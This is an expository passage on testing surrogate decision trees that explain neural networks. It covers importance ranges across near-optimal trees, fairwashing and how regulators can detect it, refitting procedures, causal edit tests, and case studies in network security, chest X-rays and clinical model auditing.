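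Correlated concepts usually have wide importance ranges. In the earlier example with A and C, replacing A with C lowered fidelity by only 1.2 percentage points. If we accept any tree within two percentage points of the best, the fidelity lost by shuffling A ranges from zero, in a tree that uses C instead, to 30 points.

However, the set of near-optimal trees changes with the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples (random draws with replacement) from a simulated data set of 124 cases. The number of near-optimal trees varied from ten to over ten thousand. In one sample, the importance of one variable ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across these trees, which suggests that a tree can perform well without relying on it. In another sample, the range was 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good tree relies on it.

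Their remedy is to average over the samples. For each of B bootstrap samples, they find all near-optimal trees and compute the share of them in which a variable's importance is at most k. The average of these shares,

(1/B) × Σ (trees in the set with importance at most k) / (trees in the set)

gives a distribution of importance that covers both sampling noise and equally good trees. About 740 samples are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points at any chosen k, with 95% confidence.

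In four simulations with known rules, the method separated all the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones, as did four of the methods compared with it. But its ranges from a single data set contained the true importance about 95% of the time, while the ranges from each of the other methods almost always missed it for at least one variable. Donnelly and colleagues also used the method to look for genes that predict how active HIV is in infected cells. The top gene had a 78% probability of having an importance above zero. The plain range from lowest to highest included zero in 96% of the bootstrap samples, so that range alone would have revealed little about this gene.

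The link between the method's results and the true importances depends on the assumption that models with nearly the right errors also have nearly the right importances. Donnelly and colleagues show that this is realistic for linear and additive models. Concept trees can easily violate it, since a tree that splits on C instead of A has nearly the same errors but gives A no importance.

These papers study trees that predict true labels, but the methods also allow trees that predict a network's outputs. The main obstacle is probably the number of concepts. Ten yes/no variables already allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees of depth 4 or less, and a concept list may have 200 entries, so it makes sense to shorten the list first.

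### Choosing a surrogate that flatters the network

If many surrogates copy a network equally well, its owner can publish the one that looks best. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) call this practice "fairwashing". They searched many rule lists, which are similar to decision trees, for ones that copied an unfair model, and found some that matched it closely but appeared considerably less unfair. Fairwashing changes only the explanation, whereas Wilhelm and Zweig's bank had to adjust its lending rule to hide a split.

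A surrogate can agree with the network on most cases and still hide a gap between groups. Suppose a network assesses 500 men and 500 women for a loan and approves 300 of the men and 200 of the women. A surrogate that refuses 50 of the approved men and approves 50 of the refused women has an approval rate of 50% for both groups. It disagrees with the network on 100 of 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 90%. Hiding a gap is even easier if one group is small. If only 100 of the 1,000 applicants are women, and the network approves 20% of them and 60% of the men, a surrogate can remove the gap by approving 40 of the women the network refuses. Its fidelity is then 96%.

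A small tree cannot pick out individual applicants, so it may not be able to reach these limits. But an owner with thousands of near-optimal trees can look for one whose errors fall where the owner needs them. A regulator can catch this by measuring fidelity separately for each group and by comparing the network's own approval rates between groups. In the last example, fidelity is only 60% for women. Having the regulator choose the query set and grow the tree is safer still.

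Vidal and Ferry see having many equally accurate models as an opportunity, because we can choose one that is also simple or fair. This is reasonable when the chosen model will make the decisions. But when a bank chooses a fair-looking surrogate to explain its network, the network still makes the decisions and is no fairer than before.

### A procedure for refitting and reporting

A published concept tree should come with a record of what happens when the whole process is repeated. One way to produce it is as follows:

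- Draw a new set of query images, or a bootstrap sample if there are no more images, and run the network on it.
- Draw a bootstrap sample of the labelled images and retrain every concept detector on it.
- Grow the tree with the same settings as before, and record its splits, the importance of each concept, and the interaction contrasts.
- Repeat this at least 100 times.
- Force each of the leading concepts to the root in turn, let CART grow the rest of the tree, and measure its fidelity on new images.

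Retraining the detectors matters because CART picks its splits from the columns they produce. If we refit only the tree, each detector's errors stay the same and the result looks more certain than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that detectors for the same concept had very different weights when trained on different image collections. Detectors trained on different samples from one collection should differ less, but there seems to be no published study of how much those differences change a concept tree. To find out which source of variation matters more, we can run the procedure once with fixed detectors and once with fixed query images.

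The last step of the procedure is a substitute for a full search of the near-optimal trees that takes less computation. It finds equally good trees that refitting would miss because CART never selects their root split. It still uses greedy splits below the root, so it will miss some good trees.

The report might look like this invented example for a network that recognises cars:

| Concept | Times at the root, of 100 | Median rank by shuffling | Middle 90% of ranks | Fidelity when forced to the root |
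|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 72 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 93% |
| Windscreen | 25 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 93% |
| Grass | 3 | 3 | 2 to 6 | 92% |
| Road | 0 | 7 | 4 to 12 | 86% |

The table shows that wheels and windscreens both rank high but not which ranks higher, whereas the original tree alone would suggest that wheels matter most. "Wheel" is at the root in 72 of the 100 refits, with a margin of error of about 9, so sampling error does not explain its lead over "windscreen". But the lead reflects how CART chooses splits, since trees with either root copy the network equally well. If a tree never splits on a concept, that concept should be ranked as tied for last in that tree, because leaving such trees out would make the concept look more important than it is.

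For interactions, we should count how often the contrast between two concepts has the same sign and exceeds what purely additive effects would produce, using Friedman and Popescu's procedure. We can't use the concepts' positions in the tree instead, because the two trees for cars and dogs have opposite orders but the same contrast when we compute it from their labels.

In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) explain individual predictions with small surrogates. They measure stability by refitting the surrogate several times and averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of the resulting importance lists. We could compute the same score for concept trees, but it can stay high even when the importance ranking reverses. The impurity decreases in the two exact trees for "A and B" have a cosine similarity of 0.85, although A matters more in one tree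 and B in the other.

Refitting can reveal only the effects of things that change between refits. In the earlier example of a network that responds only to wheels, CART put "road" at the root because roads were easier to detect. With a few thousand photographs per refit, it would do so practically every time, even with retrained detectors. The report would show no variation in the root and still be wrong about the network. Likewise, as long as "fur" is missing from the concept list for the cars and dogs, every refit will attribute its effect to "grass".

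## Testing what the tree says against the network itself

Every reading of a surrogate tree implies predictions about what the network will do when the input changes, and fidelity does not test them. Suppose the tree has "road" at its root but the network responds only to wheels. If we paint over the road in a photograph of a car and run both again, the tree's label changes but the network still outputs "car". One edited photograph can therefore reveal a mistake that refitting the tree would miss.

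### Rudin's objection and the replies

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against explaining one model with another. It argues that an explanation that captured everything the original model computes would equal that model, making the original unnecessary. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the surrogate nor the model.

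This argument is weaker if we want to know only the model's outputs. The small tree for cars and dogs always gives the same label as the network that adds 3 for a wheel and subtracts 2 for grass, although the two compute it differently.

Rudin puts more weight on the difference in computation, because a surrogate can reproduce nearly all of a model's predictions while using completely different variables. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, and Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. She would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions"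 instead of explanations.

Rudin would also rather replace the black box with a model people can read. According to her, a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Replacing the black box is harder for images, but it can be partly done. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) describes a model in which a network predicts concepts from an X-ray and a decision tree turns them into a diagnosis. The tree's splits are steps in the classifier itself, so there is no need to check that they match it, although the network that predicts the concepts is still a black box.

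Defenders of surrogates reply that a useful model need not be exactly true. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists routinely distort their theories on purpose, and that science has not required theories to be strictly true. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds the condition that users must know where and how an explanation departs from the model. *Learning from learning machines* (2021) describes surrogates as a useful source of testable hypotheses about what drives a model's predictions, and calls for methods to validate them.

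These replies justify using a surrogate, but not trusting it without testing. Physicists trust a pendulum formula that ignores air resistance because it has worked for pendulums of many lengths. A concept tree tested only for agreement with the network on unchanged photographs has no comparable record. How much testing a surrogate needs depends on the question. A summary of predictions is enough to show whether black defendants tend to get higher risk scores than white ones. But to learn whether race itself affects the score, we have to change the race in a defendant's record, keep age and criminal history the same, and run the program again.

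### An exact copy in the form of a tree

For many networks, an explanation that never disagrees with the model does exist. Aytekin argued in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022) that any neural network can be rewritten as a tree. The idea is easiest to see for networks whose units replace negative values with zero. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

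h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

output = 2h₁ − h₂

Each unit is either on (above zero) or off, and for any given combination of on and off units, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The tree therefore splits on the state of each unit, and each leaf contains the weighted sum for that combination.

| Is x₁ + x₂ above 1? | Is x₁ above x₂? | Output at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 |
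| yes | no | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 |
| no | yes | x₂ − x₁ |
| no | no | 0 |

This tree gives the network's output for every possible input, not just for those in a query set. But it can need up to 2ⁿ leaves for a network with n such units, which is about a million for 20 units and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. Some combinations of on and off are impossible, so the tree can omit their branches. With two inputs and one layer of 20 units, at most 211 combinations can occur. An image network has many thousands of inputs, so this saving may be negligible.

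*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends the proofs to convolutional and recurrent networks and gives an algorithm, RENTT, that needs less time and memory. The conversion is exact if the network's activation functions are piecewise linear, and approximate otherwise. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that image tasks may still be too large and that the trees may be too complex to understand, so they use the tree to calculate how important each input is. In cases where the correct importances were known, only their method gave the expected result, while common methods such as LIME and SHAP did not. *Analyzing feature importance with neural-network-derived trees* (2024) also derives importance scores for inputs from such trees.

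For an image network, however, the inputs are pixels. A split near the root of the exact tree would test whether a weighted sum of brightness values in a small patch exceeds a threshold, which does not correspond to a recognisable concept such as a wheel or a lawn. The split's position is also arbitrary, because the units of one layer do not depend on each other and we can put any first-layer unit at the root. Exact conversion removes Rudin's worry about wrong outputs, but readers cannot interpret the resulting tree, so people grow approximate trees over concepts and then have to test them.

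### A concept can be detectable but unused

An accurate concept detector shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but the network may not use that information. Suppose that an inner layer has one activation for "wheel" and one for "sky", and that the network computes the "car" logit as 3 × wheel + 0 × sky. A detector for "sky" would be perfect, but sky has no effect on the output. CART may still split on "sky" if most of the cars in the query set are outdoors and most of the dogs are indoors.

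Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that networks learn to encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how its word predictions changed. They found no correlation between how well a detector could find a property and how much removing it changed the predictions. Detector accuracies therefore cannot show which concepts in a tree the network uses.

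*Symbols and grounding in large language models* makes the same point about apparently symbolic structures in language models. Critics can dismiss these structures as by-products unless there is evidence that they affect behaviour. The paper also describes edits to activations that did affect behaviour. One edit made a model treat a noun as a verb. Another changed the model's stored knowledge of the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, and its expectations about his professional accomplishments changed to match.

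### Testing one prediction of the tree

The same kind of experiment can test a split in a concept tree, such as the split on "wheel" in the tree of cars and dogs.

- Find photographs with a wheel that the network labels "car". Change the wheel answer to "no" in each row of the table and record what the tree outputs.
- Remove the wheel from the photographs themselves, for example by painting over it, and run the detectors again. The wheel detector should now return "no" and the others should return what they did before. Set aside any photograph where this fails.
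- Make a control copy of each photograph by painting over an equally large area that contains no wheel.
- Run the network on all three versions and compare the changes in its output with the changes the tree predicts.

The tree predicts that removing the wheel will change the label from "car" to "dog" in the 15 photographs with both a wheel and grass. It also predicts that removing the wheel will not change the label in the 23 photographs that have a wheel but no grass and that the network labels "car". Both predictions hold for the network that adds 3 for a wheel and subtracts 2 for grass. For a network that recognises cars by their bumpers and dogs by their fur, no label changes in either group, so only the second prediction holds. Anyone who tested only photographs without grass would wrongly count that result as support for the tree.

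Labels are a coarse measure because a large drop in a logit may leave the label unchanged. If the tree was fitted to logits, we can compare sizes:

response ratio = (mean change after removing the concept − mean change after the control edit) / mean change predicted by the tree

Suppose the tree predicts that removing the wheel will lower the difference between the "car" and "dog" logits by 3.0. In the network, painting over the wheel lowers the difference by 0.9, and painting over another area lowers it by 0.3. The wheel itself then accounts for (0.9 − 0.3) / 3.0 = 0.2 of the predicted drop. Wheels matter to this network, but the other four-fifths of the predicted drop presumably comes from things that accompany wheels, such as bumpers and roads.

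It also helps to run the test in the other direction, by adding a wheel to some of the 45 photographs that have grass but no wheel. The tree predicts that their labels will change from "dog" to "car". If 12 of 15 labels change as predicted, the 80% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. With 200 photographs and the same rate, the margin would be about 6 points.

### Edits that change more than the concept

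Covering a car's wheel with a grey blot produces an image unlike any in the training data, so the network may respond to the blot rather than to the missing wheel. The control edit partly catches this problem, but only if the two blots look equally odd. An image generator can produce more natural edits. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* combines a generator with a causal model of how the concepts affect one another, and applies this combination to classifiers of celebrity portraits. However, generators learn from photographs where concepts occur together, so an edit meant to remove a wheel may also remove the bumper or the whole car. The detectors therefore need to check the edited images.

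We can avoid editing images by removing the concept from the activations instead. If a linear detector has the weights w, the simplest way is to subtract from the activations a the part that lies in the direction of w:

a′ = a − (w·a / ‖w‖²) × w

where w·a is the detector's weighted sum without its constant. The earlier wheel detector had weights 1.5 and −2 and a constant of −1. For an image with activations 2 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 2 and ‖w‖² is 6.25, so we subtract 0.32 × (1.5, −2) and get 1.52 and 1.14. The weighted sum is now zero. After this operation the detector's score is −1 for every image, so it always returns "no".

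The edit can damage other concepts. Suppose a detector for "road" uses only the first activation and returns "yes" when it exceeds 1.7. The edit lowered that activation from 2 to 1.52, so it removed the road along with the wheel. If the network's output changes, we cannot tell whether losing the road or losing the wheel caused it. Running all the other detectors on the new activations would reveal such damage, and an edit of similar size in a random direction provides a control. The edit can also remove too little, in which case a new detector trained on the edited activations may find wheels in another direction. Elazar and colleagues repeated the removal until linear detectors could no longer find the property, but each repetition also removes more information about other concepts.

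Back-up routes in a network can also hide its dependence on a concept. Suppose a network adds 3 to the "car" logit if it detects a wheel or a bumper or both. In a photograph with both, removing either one has no effect, but removing both lowers the logit by 3. A test on wheels alone would suggest that the network ignores them. So although a clear change after a clean edit is good evidence that the network depends on a concept, the absence of a change is only weak evidence that it does not. Removing related concepts together as well as separately addresses this problem.

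### Shortcuts in network-security models

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, show how much such tests can add to a tree. Their program, Trustee, copies any model with CART trees. It grows many trees on random samples of the data, adds the cases each tree gets wrong to the data for later ones, and keeps the tree with the highest fidelity. It then prunes this tree to the few branches that handle most inputs. Trustee repeats this process and selects the pruned tree that agrees most often with the others. The splits use properties of internet traffic, some named and some single bytes. The researchers treat the resulting tree as a sign of possible problems that an expert has to investigate, then test the model.

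One of the models was a convolutional network that distinguishes VPN connections (encrypted tunnels) from other traffic, using the first 784 bytes of each recording. Its published precision and recall were at least 99.9%. A tree with just three splits, on bytes 43, 47 and 49, matched all its outputs on the test data. Jacobs and colleagues found that all the non-VPN recordings started with an Ethernet header, while about 90% of the VPN recordings did not. Byte 49 was therefore a protocol number in most VPN recordings and part of a hardware address in the rest, so the tree's splits relied on an incidental difference in how people recorded the data.

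If the network worked like the tree, changing those three bytes to resemble ordinary traffic would make it misclassify every VPN recording. Jacobs and colleagues made this change and then altered longer stretches of the recordings.

| Bytes altered | Average recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
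| 0 to 127 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes had no measurable effect, so the tree's literal prediction was false despite its perfect fidelity. The evidence was much stronger for the broader suspicion it raised, that the network relies on the headers. Many header bytes differ between the two kinds of recording, and the network could evidently use others when three were misleading. Altering the first 128 bytes reduced its accuracy to about chance. But random changes to 128 bytes also produce recordings unlike any the network was trained on, and the experiment did not control for this. It would be more convincing if similar changes to 128 later bytes had left the network's performance intact.

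Jacobs and colleagues also tested a random forest that recognises Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into revealing the contents of its memory. The full surrogate had 899 nodes. The pruned one separated all Heartbleed attacks at the root by the size of the largest packet the server sent back. When the researchers left that variable out, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. Both values were high because the attackers in the data never closed their connections. The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks that did close them, and the forest missed every one.

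This confirmed that the forest had learned an artefact, but it did not confirm the root split. The new attacks had packets of about the same size as the old ones and differed mainly in timing, so the tree should still have recognised them. The forest's failure to do so suggests that it relied on timing, which did not appear in the pruned tree.

The clearest agreement between a tree and a model came from Kitsune, a group of neural networks that gives internet traffic an anomaly score. Its tree had an R² of 0.94 after pruning and split only on the number of recent packets. Jacobs and colleagues spaced out the packets of an attack so that fewer arrived each second. As the tree implied, the anomaly scores fell with the volume of traffic, into the range for harmless traffic. Some harmless traffic now got unusually high scores, perhaps because all of Kitsune's variables depend on packet counts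 and the edit disturbed them too.

Working with an attack detector that reads individual bits, the researchers repeatedly removed the variables at the top of the tree and retrained the model. With only one field of the packet header left, the model still reached an F1 of 0.990. This shows that the data contain many shortcuts. Because retraining produces a different model, finding out which shortcuts the original used requires a test that keeps its weights fixed.

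### Concepts that carry the effect in chest X-rays

Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation*, did their causal test before growing the tree. They explained a DenseNet-121, an image network trained on 473,000 chest X-rays. Their concepts were signs that radiologists mention in written reports, such as the outline of the heart or a blunted angle between the diaphragm and the ribs. A program extracted these from the reports, so nobody had to label images by hand. For each concept, they fitted a linear detector with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and took the hidden units with non-zero weights as the concept's units.

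To find out whether the network uses these units, they trained an image generator to turn an X-ray x into a similar one, x′, for which the classifier gives the opposite answer. They then ran the network on x but replaced the activations of the concept's units with those from x′. The resulting change is the concept's indirect effect:

indirect effect = average of [output with the concept's units from x′ and the rest from x] / [output for x] − 1

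If the output for x is 0.4 and the replacement raises it to 0.5, the indirect effect is 0.25. The direct effect uses the reverse combination, with the concept's units from x and everything else from x′.

Singla and colleagues examined diagnoses of an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and fluid in the lungs. The indirect effects were largest in the third of the network's four blocks, where the detectors also worked best. Randomly chosen units had little effect. Ranking concepts by indirect effect gave the same top ten as TCAV, but in a different order. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to small movements in a concept's direction. The leading concepts matched the signs that clinicians associate with each diagnosis.

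The researchers then grew a tree on the detectors' scores, starting with the highest-ranked concepts. Its recall (the share of positive cases it finds) rose at first as they added concepts, then fell as they added less relevant ones. They present the tree with the best recall. Recall does not measure false alarms, so it is a poor substitute for fidelity.

The experiment by Singla and colleagues supports the claim that units associated with these concepts carry part of the change in the classifier's output. It supports claims about single concepts less well, because x′ differs from x in everything the generator changed to reverse the answer, and one hidden unit can belong to several concepts. They did not test whether replacing a concept's units changes the output at the thresholds, or in the combinations, that the tree shows. The same replacement method could test this by running the detectors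 and the tree on the mixed activations and comparing the tree's new output with the network's.

A later method isolates concepts better. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) learns to move an X-ray's activations in the directions of named concepts to change the classifier's answer. To test a path in a tree, we could move the activations along each concept on the path in turn and check whether the answer changes where the tree predicts.

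### When models agree on the answer for different reasons

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of how often a close match in outputs comes with a close match in the response to edits. It uses language models as surrogates for one another. Researchers can examine an open model in detail and hope the findings apply to a closed one they can only query. The paper tested this hope with eleven models from four families, using 3,270 yes/no questions about short texts.

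For each question, they recorded a model's log-odds of answering "yes", then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt. They call the resulting change in log-odds the sentence's attribution. The median r² (squared correlation) between two models was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the attributions, so models that gave similar answers often depended on different sentences.

For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the r² between outputs was 0.66 over all questions but only 0.42 and 0.35 when Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by their correct answer. Much of the original agreement came from both models tending to answer "yes" when "yes" was correct. After the separation, the gap between outputs and attributions narrowed, and it reversed for questions that both models answered correctly.

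Measuring internal similarity could not replace the deletion test. The models' attention patterns, which show how strongly a model connects different parts of a text, were closely correlated, with a median r² of 0.904 between open models for one common measure. But these patterns explained less than 1% of the variation in the attributions in the median comparison.

Language models are not decision trees, so we cannot infer from these figures how large the gap would be for a concept tree. But the method is easy to apply to one. We can edit a few hundred photographs, then report r² between the tree's outputs and the network's, and r² between the changes that the edits cause in those outputs. Calculating both values within each class guards against a high r² that reflects only the difference between cars and dogs.

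### Planting a flaw to see whether the surrogate finds it

We rarely know the right explanation for a real model, so researchers can plant a dependence themselves, as Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili did with captions on photographs of cats and dogs. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran a blinded test of this kind. They trained eight models, including two neural networks, to predict death or disability after a stroke. They then made 24 flawed copies by adding a known function to the log-odds. Each flaw made the model underestimate the risk of a subgroup, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or created an abrupt step at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

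The auditor was the language model GPT-6 Astra, which could only query each model for predictions. It wrote a surrogate formula and a list of the model's problems. The formulas matched the models closely, with a mean R² of 0.976, but they typically had 128 terms, which made them hard to read. The auditor identified the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, a logistic regression with the smallest of the reversed effects. The surrogates for the logistic regressions all had an R² of at least 0.96, so the auditor could copy a model closely and still miss its flaw.

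Most of the other problems the auditor listed did not hold up. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 reports by querying the models, and 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Many of the failed reports described real effects that were smaller than the test required, but 15% of the checkable reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model at all. The auditor listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. A program written to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24 planted flaws, but its authors knew what to look for.

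These surrogates were sums of terms, not trees. There seems to be no published test of this kind for a concept tree, but one would be simple to run. We could label the query photographs for grass by hand, subtract 2 from the "car" logit of every photograph with grass, and grow the tree again with the same detectors and settings. If "grass" gains no importance and the gap between the tree's predictions for photographs with and without grass does not widen, the procedure cannot detect an effect of that size. We could then infer very little about the network from a concept's absence from the original tree.
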